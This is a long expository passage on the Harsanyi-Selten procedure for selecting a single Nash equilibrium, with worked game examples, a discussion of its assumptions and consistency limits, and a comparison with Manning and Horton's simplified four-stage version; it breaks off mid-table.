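# The Harsanyi-Selten procedure for selecting one Nash equilibrium, and which of its steps decides

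## Why a game with several equilibria needs a selection rule

The Harsanyi-Selten procedure chooses exactly one Nash equilibrium in any game with finitely many players and actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Many games have several, and the definition gives no reason to expect one rather than another. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out their full answer to this problem in their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*.

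Harsanyi and Selten's procedure has many steps, and it is unclear how much each one matters. In *General Social Agents*, the economists Manning and Horton (2026) ran a shorter, four-stage computer version on about 1,500 two-player games. They report that one of the first three stages settles the choice in the vast majority of games and that the fourth "is barely used". The fourth stage is the tracing procedure, which moves step by step from the players' initial beliefs about one another to one equilibrium. The 1988 theory also uses tracing in earlier steps, so this finding alone does not show that tracing is barely used there.

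### Games, strategies and equilibria

The procedure applies to noncooperative games, in which players cannot make enforceable agreements. At a Nobel seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Harsanyi credited Nash with distinguishing these from cooperative games.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gave the definitions that the field still uses. A finite game has a finite number of players. Each player has a finite list of pure strategies, which are the actions open to that player, and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each pure strategy, that add up to 1. Players choose simultaneously and independently, and they evaluate mixed strategies by their expected payoff.

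Write s for a full set of strategies, one per player, and uᵢ(s) for player i's expected payoff. Write uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for what player i gets by switching alone to the strategy tᵢ while the others keep to s. A best reply is a strategy that makes this payoff as large as possible. Then s is a Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy is a best reply to the others:

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy tᵢ.

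A mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average over the player's own actions, so a mixture can be a best reply only if every action it uses with positive probability is also a best reply. In a mixed equilibrium, each player is therefore indifferent among the actions they mix. This makes mixed equilibria easy to compute, because the indifference equations give the probabilities.

An equilibrium is strict if each player's strategy is the only best reply to the other players' strategies. Strict equilibria consist of pure strategies, since a player who mixes could drop one of the actions without lowering their payoff. Harsanyi pointed out at the Nobel seminar that this makes mixed equilibria potentially unstable. Some games have no strict equilibrium.

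A two-player game is symmetric if both players have the same actions and swapping their roles swaps their payoffs. In a symmetric equilibrium of such a game, both players use the same strategy.

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. His proof adjusts the probabilities with which players choose their actions. For each action a of player i, let g(a) be the gain from switching to a, or zero if there is none. The player's new probability for a is the old one plus g(a), divided by 1 plus the sum of all that player's gains. The adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some combination of strategies unchanged, which happens only when no player can gain by switching. The adjustment also treats interchangeable players alike, so the same argument, restricted to symmetric strategies, shows that every symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium.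 Neither result limits how many equilibria a game can have.

### Nash's argument for a single prediction

In his 1950 doctoral thesis, Nash explained why rational players should play an equilibrium, in a passage that Eric van Damme, a game theorist at Tilburg, discussed at the Nobel seminar. Nash started from three principles: "a rational prediction should be unique", the players should be able to deduce it and use it, and knowing it should not lead anyone to act against it.

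Suppose a theorist predicts one strategy for each player, and every player knows the prediction and expects the others to follow it. If a player's predicted strategy is not a best reply to the others' strategies, that player will choose a different one, and the prediction will be wrong. A prediction is therefore self-enforcing only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

Nash's argument assumes that a game has a unique prediction and concludes that this prediction must be an equilibrium. It doesn't show how to find the prediction when there are several equilibria. Van Damme (2002) treats this as central to the selection problem in the survey *Strategic Equilibrium*, arguing that Nash's reasoning makes sense only if theorists can single out one equilibrium in each game. A player needs a belief about what the others will do to identify a best reply, and the equilibrium condition supplies that belief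 only after everyone knows which equilibrium is meant.

From the 1960s on, game theorists proposed many refinements of Nash equilibrium, for instance to exclude equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. These refinements do not help much to select a single equilibrium, because many games have more than one strict equilibrium and, as van Damme notes, a strict equilibrium passes every test of self-enforcement that anyone had proposed.

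Nash's thesis also contains a second interpretation, which he called "mass action", that avoids the problem. Large populations play the game repeatedly, learn from experience which actions do well, and settle into a stable pattern. Each equilibrium is then a possible resting point, and the history of play can determine which one they reach. The need for a general selection rule therefore depends on the first interpretation, where fully rational players meet once and have nothing to go on except the rules of the game.

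### Two examples

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch smaller animals alone. Each player has a risky action and a safe one. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other plays risky | Other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Safe | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both play risky, a player who switches alone drops from 4 to 3. If both play safe, a player who switches alone drops from 2 to 0, so both outcomes are strict equilibria. The game also has a mixed equilibrium. Let p be the probability that the other player takes the risky action. Playing risky then yields an expected payoff of 4p, and playing safe yields 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. These are equal when p = 2/3, so in the mixed equilibrium each player takes the risky action with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 8/3. All three equilibria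 are symmetric.

The number 2/3 is also the threshold for playing risky. A player who thinks the other will play risky with probability below 2/3 does better by playing safe, even though both players would prefer the outcome that pays 4.

In the usual story of the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but have different favourite events, and each must choose without consulting the other. Calling the choices "own favourite" and "other's favourite" is useful because it makes the game symmetric.

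| | Other picks own favourite | Other picks other's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Own favourite | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Other's favourite | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If both players insist or both give way, they end up at different events and each gets 0. If one insists and the other gives way, they meet, and the one who insists gets 3 while the other gets 1. Either player can be the one who insists, so there are two such outcomes, neither of them symmetric. Both are strict equilibria, because the player who insists would fall from 3 to 0 by switching, and the one who gives way would fall from 1 to 0.

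Let q be the probability that the other player insists on his own favourite. Insisting yields an expected payoff of 3(1 − q) and giving way yields q, and these are equal at q = 3/4. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each player therefore insists with probability 3/4. They meet with probability 3/8, and each expects a payoff of 3/4, which is less than the 1 that the less favoured player gets in either pure equilibrium. The 1988 theory nevertheless selects this equilibrium, because Harsanyi and Selten require symmetric games to have symmetric solutions.

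Each example has two pure equilibria and one mixed one. Van Damme cites a result by Gul and colleagues that a game with k pure equilibria, where k is at least 1, and no accidental ties in its payoffs has at least 2k − 1 equilibria in total, so such a game with two pure equilibria has at least three. One game in Manning and Horton's sample, in which two players each pick a whole number from a short range, has far more, with 10,051 symmetric equilibria.

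Having several equilibria would be harmless if each player could choose a strategy from any of them and the result were always an equilibrium. Nash called games with this property solvable. Two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, always have it. The stag hunt lacks it, because if one player aims at the first equilibrium and the other at the second, they get 0 and 3, and at least one of them regrets the choice. In the battle of the sexes, players who each aim at the equilibrium they prefer both get nothing.

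Nash listed two small games with several equilibria in 1951 and marked them "unsolvable". In one, each player earns 1 if their choices match, which can happen in two ways, and loses 10 if they don't. He remarked that "empirical tests show a tendency" toward one equilibrium of the other game, but gave no details. Van Damme suggested at the Nobel seminar that this equilibrium is the less risky one, an idea that Harsanyi and Selten had made precise.

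A theorist could recommend a set of actions to each player instead of a single strategy. The best-known theory of this type, rationalizability, repeatedly eliminates every action that is not a best reply to some belief about which of the remaining actions the other players will take. It eliminates nothing in the stag hunt, where the risky action is a best reply for a player who is confident that the other will also take it, and the safe action is a best reply for a player who doubts this. It also eliminates nothing in the battle of the sexes, so in both games a theorist who gives up uniqueness has no advice to offer.

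### From tracing to the 1988 theory and its short version

Nash solved the selection problem for one important game. In his bargaining model, two players each name a demand, and each gets it if the two demands are compatible. Every efficient division is then an equilibrium. Nash made the boundary between compatible and incompatible demands uncertain, so that a slightly excessive pair still had some chance of success. He showed that as this uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria converge to the division with the largest product of the two players' gains. Harsanyi and Selten wanted to extend this bargaining solution to players who lack full information about each other, and van Damme traces their general theory back to that attempt.

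Harsanyi proposed a solution based on risk dominance in 1964. Roughly, one equilibrium risk-dominates another if players who are unsure which of the two to expect end up at the first. The tracing procedure followed in 1975, in the same journal volume as Selten's paper on equilibria that survive small mistakes, which the later theory also drew on. *A solution concept for n-person noncooperative games* (Harsanyi 1976) presented the first joint solution concept. It first assigns each player a prior, a probability distribution representing what the others initially expect of him, and then applies the tracing procedure to those priors. If a game contained smaller component games, Harsanyi solved these first in the same way, so tracing produced the solution at every level. In Manning and Horton's program, tracing became a last resort.

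The book developed through working papers from Bielefeld University. In 1980 Harsanyi and Selten issued *A non-cooperative solution theory with cooperative applications. Chapter 1* and, under the same title, a second chapter on the consequences of desirable properties. They still planned to include cooperative applications, which remodel a cooperative game as a noncooperative bargaining game and solve that. Under the final title, the chapter order changed. A chapter on games in standard form (1980) became the second, and the chapter on desirable properties (1982) became the third. *A general theory of equilibrium selection in games. Chapter 5* (1984) set out the solution concept four years before the book appeared.

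Harsanyi later replaced the Harsanyi-Selten procedure in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995). The new theory measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from this a theoretical probability for every equilibrium, and selects the most probable. Work on tracing has also continued, and *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) applies a related method to games in which the players' only task is to coordinate.

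Manning and Horton turned to the 1988 theory because they needed one equilibrium per game as a benchmark for testing how well AI agents predict people's choices in unfamiliar games. Their four-stage version, first circulated in 2025 and revised in March 2026, handles only symmetric two-player games. The table compares it with the 1988 theory as van Damme describes it. A primitive formation, in the fourth row, is a smallest possible set of strategies that contains every best reply to beliefs confined to that set.

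| Task | 1988 theory | Four-stage version |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for mistakes | Initialization: a small, equal chance of playing any action by mistake | No such stage |
| Split the game | Decomposition into cells, groups whose incentives do not depend on outsiders | No such stage |
| Remove or merge actions | Reduction | No such stage |
| List the candidates | One equilibrium per primitive formation, which tracing supplies | Stage 1: all Nash equilibria, in connected components |
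| Compare payoffs | Payoff dominance, with priority over risk | Stage 2: payoff filter |
| Compare risks | Risk dominance, whose definition uses tracing | Stage 3: symmetry filter, then a risk index |
| Settle what remains | Tracing from an even mixture of the remaining candidates | Stage 4: tracing from a uniform prior |

Summaries of the 1988 theory disagree on the number of its steps. Van Damme mentions "five main steps" but lists four, because he includes the splitting into formations in the final step, the solution. Manning and Horton also attribute a "four-stage procedure" to Harsanyi and Selten, but all their stages correspond to parts of van Damme's fourth step. His first three steps prepare the game and have no counterpart in their program. Van Damme also uses "decomposition" to mean splitting up a game, while Manning and Horton use it to mean grouping its equilibria. Manning and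 Horton report that their first three stages, which are the grouping of equilibria, the payoff filter, and the comparison by symmetry and risk, nearly always decide the selection.

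## What the procedure assumes about a game

Van Damme's survey derives the 1988 theory from three postulates. A theory of rational play should recommend exactly one strategy to each player, the recommendation should be self-enforcing, and the theory should apply to every game, whatever situation the game comes from. The first two are close to Nash's principles. The third means that the procedure uses only the information in the game's description, so before applying it an analyst should check that the description has the right form and omits nothing that matters to the players.

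### Finitely many players and actions

The game must be finite, partly because the procedure assumes that players choose every action by mistake with the same small probability. With infinitely many actions, these probabilities would add up to more than 1.

Infinite games may also have no suitable equilibrium to select. In an example from van Damme, chance sets a number t to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Player 1 sees t and picks any number x from 0 to 2. Player 2 sees x but not t, and picks any number y from 0 to 2. Player 1 gets (x − t)(y − t) and player 2 gets (1 − x)y.

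Player 2's best answer is 2 if x is below 1, 0 if x is above 1, and anything if x is 1. With t = 0, player 1 gets xy and wants x as close to 1 as possible without passing it. The payoff approaches 2, but player 1 can reach 2 only if player 2 answers x = 1 with y = 2. With t = 2, player 1 wants x just above 1 and can reach 2 only if player 2 answers x = 1 with y = 0. Player 2 cannot do both, so player 1 has no best choice for at least one value of t. Restricting the players to a finite grid of numbers restores an equilibrium, but the analyst then has to check that the solution does not depend on the grid's spacing.

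### Payoffs that everyone knows

All players must know the payoffs, know that the others know them, and so on. A game with private information can still meet this condition if the modeller describes each player's information as a type. Chance draws the type, only that player sees it, and everyone knows the probabilities. The number t in the last example is a type. Harsanyi and Selten treat each type as a separate decision maker, or agent. More generally, they assign an agent to every point at which a player may have to decide, and all agents of one player share that player's payoffs.

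Small departures from common knowledge can change the result. Hans Carlsson and van Damme studied a stag hunt in which each player observes the payoffs with a slight error. Both players may be nearly certain that the risky outcome pays more and still play safe, because each worries that the other is worried enough to play safe. In the game without errors, the 1988 theory selects the risky outcome.

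Payoffs must also measure expected utility, so that a player prefers one gamble to another exactly when its average payoff is higher. A ranking of the outcomes is not enough. If the best payoff in the stag hunt rises from 4 to 10, each player still ranks the four outcomes in the same order. But if the other player plays risky with probability p, playing risky now yields 10p on average and playing safe yields 2 + p, so risky is better once p exceeds 2/9 instead of 2/3. Using amounts of money as payoffs means assuming that players care only about their own average earnings. Manning and Horton do this when they compute equilibria from the points that their subjects could earn.

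The unit for measuring payoffs is arbitrary and can differ between players. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes none of that player's choices. The analyst never has to compare one player's utility with another's.

### No binding agreements

The procedure assumes that players can commit only through moves in the game. If they could commit in other ways, a recommendation would not have to be self-enforcing. Suppose two firms both earn more when both keep their prices high than when both undercut, but each gains by undercutting, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to undercut, so the procedure must select it. If the firms had an enforceable contract, they would keep their prices high, and the prediction would be wrong.

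The remedy is to include the commitment as a move in the game. If one partner in the battle of the sexes can buy a non-refundable ticket and show it to the other, buying the ticket is a first move, and the other partner chooses after seeing it. Unenforceable promises are a separate question, which belongs with the comparison of payoffs.

### Expectations from the game's structure alone

Harsanyi and Selten call their third postulate the assumption of endogenous expectations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes beliefs about other players as endogenous in game theory generally, meaning that players work them out from their opponents' payoffs and rationality. Harsanyi and Selten's version is stricter because it excludes every other source of belief, including past play, local custom and the names of the actions.

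A universal theory needs this restriction, since a theory that relied on custom would have no answer in games without one. But the restriction gives poor results in games that people normally solve by custom. Drivers choosing a side of the road are in roughly the position of the players in Nash's "unsolvable" matching game, who get 1 for a match and −10 for a mismatch. Drivers avoid collisions because everyone knows the local rule, which the 1988 theory cannot use. The payoffs are the same for both matching outcomes, so a single recommendation cannot favour either, and each player has to choose each action with probability 1/2, for an expected payoff of −4.5. An analyst who knows of a convention that the players share should use it instead of the procedure.

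By the same reasoning, a symmetric game must have a symmetric solution. Suppose the theory recommends strategy s to player 1 and strategy t to player 2. If the players swap names, the recommendations move with them, so the theory should now recommend t to player 1 and s to player 2. But swapping names in a symmetric game leaves the payoff table unchanged, so the theory must still recommend s to player 1 and t to player 2. Because the solution is unique, s and t must be the same strategy. This is why the 1988 theory selects the mixed equilibrium in the battle of the sexes.

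The four-stage version also looks for equilibria that treat the players alike, but it is less strict about the names of actions. When two equilibria tie on its measure of risk, Manning and Horton's program keeps the one it encounters first. In Nash's matching game, the order of the computed list would determine which of the two matching outcomes it selects, so renaming the actions could change the selection.

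### Subgames and the moves that lead to them

A subgame is the part of a game that follows a point at which all players know what has happened. If expectations depend only on structure, it cannot matter how the players reached the subgame. Harsanyi and Selten therefore require subgame consistency, which means that the solution of the whole game must prescribe, within each subgame, the solution that the subgame would have on its own. They also require truncation consistency, which lets an analyst replace a subgame with the payoffs of its solution, solve the shorter game, and get the same answer for the remaining moves. Together, these requirements let an analyst solve a game backwards from the end.

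They also prevent players from basing their choices on events that leave the payoffs unchanged. Suppose the couple in the battle of the sexes watch a coin toss before choosing, with heads standing for one event and tails for the other. If both follow the coin, each gets 3 or 1 with equal probability and expects 2, and neither gains by deviating. But the game after the toss is still the battle of the sexes, so the 1988 theory prescribes the same mixed equilibrium as before, and each player expects 3/4.

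A more common objection concerns moves that no rational player would make. Van Damme discusses a game in which two players take turns either taking the money on a table or leaving it to grow. Player 1 can take 1, then player 2 can take 2, then player 1 can take 4. If one player takes the money, the other gets nothing. If neither does, both get 3. Player 1 prefers 4 to 3, so would take the money on the last turn. Player 2 should therefore take the 2 before that, and player 1 should take the 1 at the start.

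Suppose that player 1 leaves the first dollar. Subgame consistency requires player 2 to treat this as a slip, expect player 1 to be rational from then on, and take the 2. But player 2 has just seen player 1 act irrationally. If player 2 thinks that player 1 will leave the money again with probability above 2/3, leaving the 2 is better. And if player 1 expects player 2 to leave it with probability above 1/4, leaving the first dollar was not irrational, because the chance to take the 4 later is worth more than 1 on average. Van Damme calls the assumption of persistent rationality unattractive for this kind of reason.

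### The outside option

The choice to treat a surprising move as a slip matters most when the move could reveal a plan. In another of van Damme's examples, player 1 can either take a sure payoff of 2, leaving player 2 with 0, or enter the battle of the sexes. Player 2 chooses only if player 1 enters.

| | Player 2 insists | Player 2 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure payoff | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
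| Enter and insist | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Enter and give way | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Under the 1988 theory, the solution of the battle of the sexes is worth 3/4 to player 1, so player 1 takes the certain payoff of 2 instead. If player 1 enters anyway, player 2 treats the entry as a mistake, learns nothing from it, and insists on player 2's own preferred outcome with probability 3/4.

Forward induction leads to a different outcome. It requires players to interpret earlier moves, wherever possible, as part of a plan that makes sense for the whole game. Entering and then giving way yields at most 1, less than the sure 2, so it cannot be part of such a plan. If player 1 enters, player 2 should infer that player 1 is going to insist, and should give way to get 1 rather than 0. Player 1 then gets 3 by entering, so on this view taking the sure payoff of 2 is not self-enforcing.

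Harsanyi and Selten assign player 1's two decisions to separate agents, and the agent who decides whether to enter cannot signal what the other will do. Van Damme accepts that taking the sure payoff is perfectly sensible once the decisions are separate. Forward induction instead treats player 1 as a single planner whose first move is evidence about the second.

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argue for the forward-induction outcome without appealing to signals. They hold that a solution should not change when the analyst lists a mixture of existing strategies as a separate strategy, since the player could have used it all along. One such mixture, offered to player 1 as a third action after entry, is to accept the sure payoff with probability 3/4 and otherwise insist. It yields 1.5 on average if player 2 insists and 2.25 if player 2 gives way, while giving way yields 1 and 0 respectively.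 Player 1 will therefore never give way after entering, so player 2 must give way, and solving backwards gives player 1 a payoff of 3. The 1988 theory avoids this conclusion only by treating the game with the added action as a different game.

Forward induction has its own drawback, because it makes the right outcome in the battle of the sexes depend on the larger game around it. If player 2 has the outside option instead, the same reasoning gives player 2 the payoff of 3. The battle of the sexes then has no single solution, which conflicts directly with endogenous expectations.

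It can also reward a player for having a useless option. Suppose that, before the battle of the sexes, player 1 can publicly destroy 1 unit of their own payoff. Destroying it and then giving way yields at most 0, which player 1 can always beat. Destroying it would therefore show that player 1 intends to insist, so player 2 would give way and player 1 would get 3 − 1 = 2. But then a player 1 who destroys nothing must also intend to insist, since giving way yields at most 1. Player 2 gives way again, and player 1 gets the full 3. Under the 1988 theory the option has no effect, because the battle of the sexes follows either way.

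Van Damme considers both positions coherent and leaves the choice to the reader. The 1988 theory fits best when a different person decides at each stage, or when a slip is the most likely explanation for a surprising move. It fits poorly when one person plans all of a player's moves and the opponents will try to infer the plan.

### Holding some players' strategies fixed

Subgame consistency applies only to what follows a point in the game. A stronger condition, called consistency, applies to any group of players. If some players commit to their parts of a solution, the others face a smaller game, and consistency requires the others' parts to be a solution of that game. Nash equilibrium has this property because the remaining players' strategies are still best replies.

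Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, proved that a solution rule must admit every Nash equilibrium of every game if it is consistent, always gives at least one solution, and in one-player games selects exactly the strategies that maximize the player's payoff. Such a rule therefore cannot select among equilibria. The proof covers finite games with mixed strategies and a class of games with continuous strategies and payoffs.

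Part of the result is easy to see. If all players but one commit themselves, the remaining player must maximize, so every solution is a Nash equilibrium. It is more surprising that the rule cannot leave any equilibrium out. The stag hunt shows how this can happen. Add a third player, who chooses "on" or "off":

- If the third player chooses on, players 1 and 2 play the usual stag hunt.
- If the third player chooses off, players 1 and 2 each get 1 for playing safe and 0 for playing risky.
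- The third player gets 0 for off. On yields 1 if player 1 plays safe and −3 if player 1 plays risky.

Suppose that player 1 plays *risky* with positive probability in an equilibrium. This can be a best reply only if player 2 plays *risky* with probability at least 2/3, and player 2 will do so only if player 1 does too. But then the third player prefers *off*, which makes *safe* the better action for players 1 and 2. So player 1 must play *safe*, the third player chooses *on*, and player 2 plays *safe*. This is the only equilibrium, and since the solution cannot be empty, it must be the solution. If the third player now commits to *on*, players 1 and 2 are left with the ordinary stag hunt, and by consistency "both play *safe*" is a solution of it.

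Swapping "safe" and "risky" in the payoffs that apply when the third player chooses off, and in the third player's own payoffs, gives a second game. In its only equilibrium, players 1 and 2 play risky and the third player chooses on. By the same argument, "both play risky" is also a solution of the stag hunt. A rule that meets the three conditions must accept both outcomes, so it cannot choose between them.

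The conditions conflict, and a defender of selection has to give up consistency. Allowing an empty solution would abandon the aim of a universal theory. The one-player condition can be weakened slightly, since a theory with a single answer cannot list every best action when several tie. But the conflict remains, because the stag hunt argument uses only the requirement that a lone player never choose an inferior action.

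The 1988 theory violates it. Suppose player 2 commits to the solution of the battle of the sexes, which is to insist with probability 3/4. Player 1 then gets the same payoff from either action. The theory replaces tied actions with their even mixture, so in the smaller game player 1 should insist with probability 1/2.

Giving up consistency is defensible. In the three-player games, players 1 and 2 know that the third player could choose off, and a commitment removes that possibility. They face the stag hunt's payoffs with or without the commitment, but their reasons for expecting a particular outcome differ. Harsanyi and Selten keep a form of consistency for cells, but players 1 and 2 do not form a cell here because the third player's choice affects their incentives.

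### Further limits of the four-stage version

Manning and Horton's program requires a symmetric two-player game in which the players move simultaneously. All the games in their sample have this form by design, since both players choose a whole number from the same range under the same rules. If a game becomes symmetric only when the units of one player's payoffs are changed, the analyst has to change them first. The outside-option game does not qualify, because only player 1 has the option. Players who move simultaneously have no earlier move to interpret, so the program's results are not evidence about how the 1988 theory performs in games with several stages.

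The program also needs a finite list of the game's equilibria. Manning and Horton computed these lists with Gambit, an open-source package for game theory, and obtained a selection in 1,487 of 1,500 games. They left the other 13 out of the comparison with equilibrium play because degenerate payoffs kept the code from converging. Ties in the payoffs can also give a game infinitely many equilibria, which no finite list can contain. For instance, if all outcomes have the same payoffs, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

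## Simplifying the game before comparing equilibria

Before comparing any equilibria under the 1988 theory, the analyst gives each decision to a separate agent, adds a small chance of mistakes, splits the game where possible, removes or merges some actions, and then finds the sets of actions that supply the first candidates. Manning and Horton's program omits these steps, but they can decide the selection, because they determine which equilibria reach the later comparisons and in some games leave only one.

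### A separate agent for each decision

Game theorists usually describe a game in extensive form or normal form. The extensive form is a tree that shows who moves when and what they know at that point. The normal form is a table in which every player picks one complete plan for the whole game. The 1988 theory uses the standard form, which lies between the two and lists all the agents, the actions open to each, and the player each agent belongs to.

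According to Van Damme, separate agents help to guarantee that the solution is reasonable at every decision, even one that the players do not expect to reach. He adds that recording which agents belong to each player ensures that all of a player's agents have the same expectations about the opponents.

*On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories* (van Damme, 1990) shows with a small example that the choice of form can change the solution. Player 1 can stop, which gives each player a payoff of 2, or continue. If player 1 continues, both players choose left or right at the same time.

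| After player 1 continues | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays left | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays right | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

In standard form, player 1 has two agents, and the theory first solves the game in the table separately. That game has two strict equilibria, and neither is better for both players. The theory's comparison by risk favours the one that gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 4. Player 1's first agent therefore expects only 1 from continuing, so it stops and each player gets 2.

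In normal form, player 1 picks a complete plan. Continuing and then playing right yields at most 1, so the theory removes that plan. The two plans that begin with stopping have the same consequences, so the theory merges them. Player 1 can then either stop or continue and play left. If player 1 intends to stop, player 2's choice matters only when player 1 continues by mistake, so player 2 would lose almost nothing by switching from right to left. If player 1 continues and both play left, each player would lose about 1 by switching. The risk comparison now favours this second outcome, which gives the players 3 and 1.

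### A small chance of every mistake

The analyst next perturbs the game uniformly. Suppose an agent has m actions and intends to play action x with probability s(x). In the uniformly perturbed game, the agent actually plays x with probability

(1 − mε)s(x) + ε,

where ε is a small positive number that is the same for all agents and actions. The agents still have the same actions to choose from, but each payoff is now an average that includes the possible mistakes. The analyst carries out all the remaining steps in this perturbed game and then lets ε go to zero. The solution of the original game is the limit. The 1988 book doesn't examine whether the limit always exists. According to van Damme, it refers readers to a working paper from 1977, which suggests that there should be no difficulties.

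A game with two actions shows why the theory introduces mistakes. Each player gets 1 if both play A and 0 otherwise. "Both play B" is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone still gets 0. But it is a poor recommendation because playing A can never hurt and might help. In the perturbed game, a player who intends B plays A with probability ε. Against such a player, intending A yields ε(1 − ε), while intending B yields only ε². "Both play B" is therefore no longer an equilibrium, however small ε is, and the theory cannot select it.

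Selten had introduced this idea in 1975 as perfect equilibrium. An equilibrium is perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of games in which agents play every action by mistake with some small positive probability. His definition lets these probabilities differ between actions, while the 1988 theory makes them equal.

Equal mistakes also determine what players believe after a surprising move. Mitzkewitz (2017), in *Equilibrium Selection and Simple Signaling Games*, applied the theory to games with a sender, who is one of two types, and a receiver, who does not know which. The sender can stay outside, which ends the game, or go inside, and then the receiver must respond. Suppose both types do better outside whatever the receiver does. Each type then goes inside only by mistake, with probability ε. If the sender is of type 1 with probability p, a receiver who sees the sender go inside believes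 that it is type 1 with probability

pε / (pε + (1 − p)ε) = p.

The receiver learns nothing from the surprising move. Other theories of signalling games add special rules for what the receiver believes after such a move, but here that belief follows from the assumption about mistakes.

### Splitting the game into cells

A cell is a group of agents whose incentives do not depend on anyone outside the group. Let s stand for the strategies of the agents in the group and t for the strategies of everyone else. For a player i with an agent in the group, write uᵢ(s, t) for the player's payoff, and vᵢ(s) for the payoff when every outsider mixes all available actions evenly. The group is a cell if, for every such player and every t,

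uᵢ(s, t) = αᵢ(t)vᵢ(s) + βᵢ(t) for all s, with αᵢ(t) > 0.

Outsiders may thus add a constant to an insider's payoffs or multiply them by a positive number, neither of which affects the insider's choices.

Suppose two hunters play the stag hunt while a spectator bets on what one of them will do. The hunters form a cell because their payoffs do not depend on the spectator's bet. The best bet depends on what the hunters do, so the spectator does not form a cell. The analyst solves the stag hunt first and then finds the best bet given its solution.

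The mistakes make this step work for games with several stages. In the outside-option game, player 1 first chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and entering the battle of the sexes. Let q be the probability that player 1's first agent enters. If the strategies in the battle of the sexes are worth w₁ to player 1 and w₂ to player 2, the players expect

qw₁ + 2(1 − q) and qw₂.

If q is positive, it only rescales w₁ and w₂ and adds a constant, so player 1's second agent and player 2 form a cell. In the perturbed game, q is at least ε. Without mistakes, q could be zero, and the condition would then fail because nothing the two agents did would affect anyone's payoff. Van Damme notes that every subgame corresponds to a cell after perturbation.

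If two cells overlap, the agents they share also form a cell. So any game that splits into cells has smallest ones, called elementary cells, which do not overlap. The analyst solves these first, fixes their agents' strategies at that solution, and then solves the rest of the game. In the outside-option game, this means reasoning backwards from the end.

### Removing and merging actions

Once a game no longer splits, the analyst removes inferior actions from the agents' lists. An action is inferior if the same agent has another action that is a best reply whenever the first is, and in some further cases too.

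The most familiar inferior actions are dominated ones. One action weakly dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. It strictly dominates the other if it does better in every case. But an action can be inferior without being even weakly dominated. Suppose an opponent plays left or right, and an agent has three actions. "Up" gives a payoff of 2 against left and 0 against right, "down" gives 0 against left and 2 against right, and "middle" always gives 1. Middle is a best reply only if the agent thinks left and right are equally likely. Up is a best reply then too, and also whenever the agent thinks left is more likely, so middle is inferior. Yet neither up, down nor any mixture of them weakly dominates middle. Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics (2014) use the closely related term "weakly inferior" for an action in a two-player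 game that is either weakly dominated or equivalent to a mixture of other actions, as middle is here.

The theory also merges actions when the player choosing between them has no reason to prefer one. If all players are indifferent between some of an agent's actions, the theory replaces these actions with their even mixture, called their centroid. It then does the same for actions between which only the agent's own player is indifferent, whatever the others do. Mitzkewitz calls such actions semiduplicates. For example, a judge who cares only about a fixed salary may have to decide between two claimants. The two rulings are semiduplicates because the judge is indifferent between them but the claimants are not. Under the theory, the claimants expect each ruling with probability 1/2.

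Removing an action can make the game split further. Suppose the spectator at the stag hunt gets 2 for a correct bet and 1 for a wrong one, but can also frighten away the stag instead of betting, for a payoff of 0. If the stag is gone, a hunter gets nothing from playing risky but still gets something from playing safe. The hunters do not form a cell at first, because the spectator can change their incentives. But frightening the stag is always worse for the spectator than either bet, so the analyst removes that action. The hunters' incentives then no longer depend on the spectator, so they form a cell and the game can be split again. The analyst repeats splitting and reduction until neither is possible.

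Removing an action only stops agents from choosing it intentionally. The spectator still frightens the stag by mistake with probability ε, and the hunters' payoffs include this possibility.

These steps can solve a game without any need to compare two equilibria by payoff or risk. In one of Mitzkewitz's signalling games, suppose a type 1 sender gets 3 by staying outside and at most 2 by going inside, while a type 2 sender gets 0 outside and at least 1 inside. Going inside is then inferior for type 1, and staying outside is inferior for type 2. A receiver who sees the sender go inside can be almost certain that the sender is type 2, and chooses the best response to that type.

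### Formations and the first candidates

If the simplified game still has several equilibria, the theory considers only some of them. It starts from formations. A formation is a set of actions for each agent such that, if an agent believes the others will choose only from their sets, all of its best replies are in its own set. This must hold even if the agent believes the others' choices are correlated. A formation is primitive if it contains no smaller formation.

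A strict equilibrium is a primitive formation by itself. Let each agent's set contain only that agent's equilibrium action. The only belief confined to these sets is that the others will play the equilibrium. Because the equilibrium is strict, the agent's only best reply to this belief is the equilibrium action, so the sets make up a formation. Each set has only one action, so the formation contains no smaller one.

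Harsanyi and Selten included this step for the sake of stability. In a mixed equilibrium, a player whose beliefs are even slightly off usually has a reason to play something else. In a strict equilibrium, the equilibrium action remains the best reply as long as the player is confident enough that the others will play their parts. Harsanyi and Selten therefore preferred strict equilibria, but they needed a substitute for games that have none. Primitive formations are stable in a similar way, because best replies stay inside a formation even if an agent attaches a small probability to actions outside it.

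The next game has one primitive formation of each kind. Player 1 wants to match player 2's choice of heads or tails, player 2 wants to avoid a match, and both have a third action, "exit".

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails | Player 2: exit |
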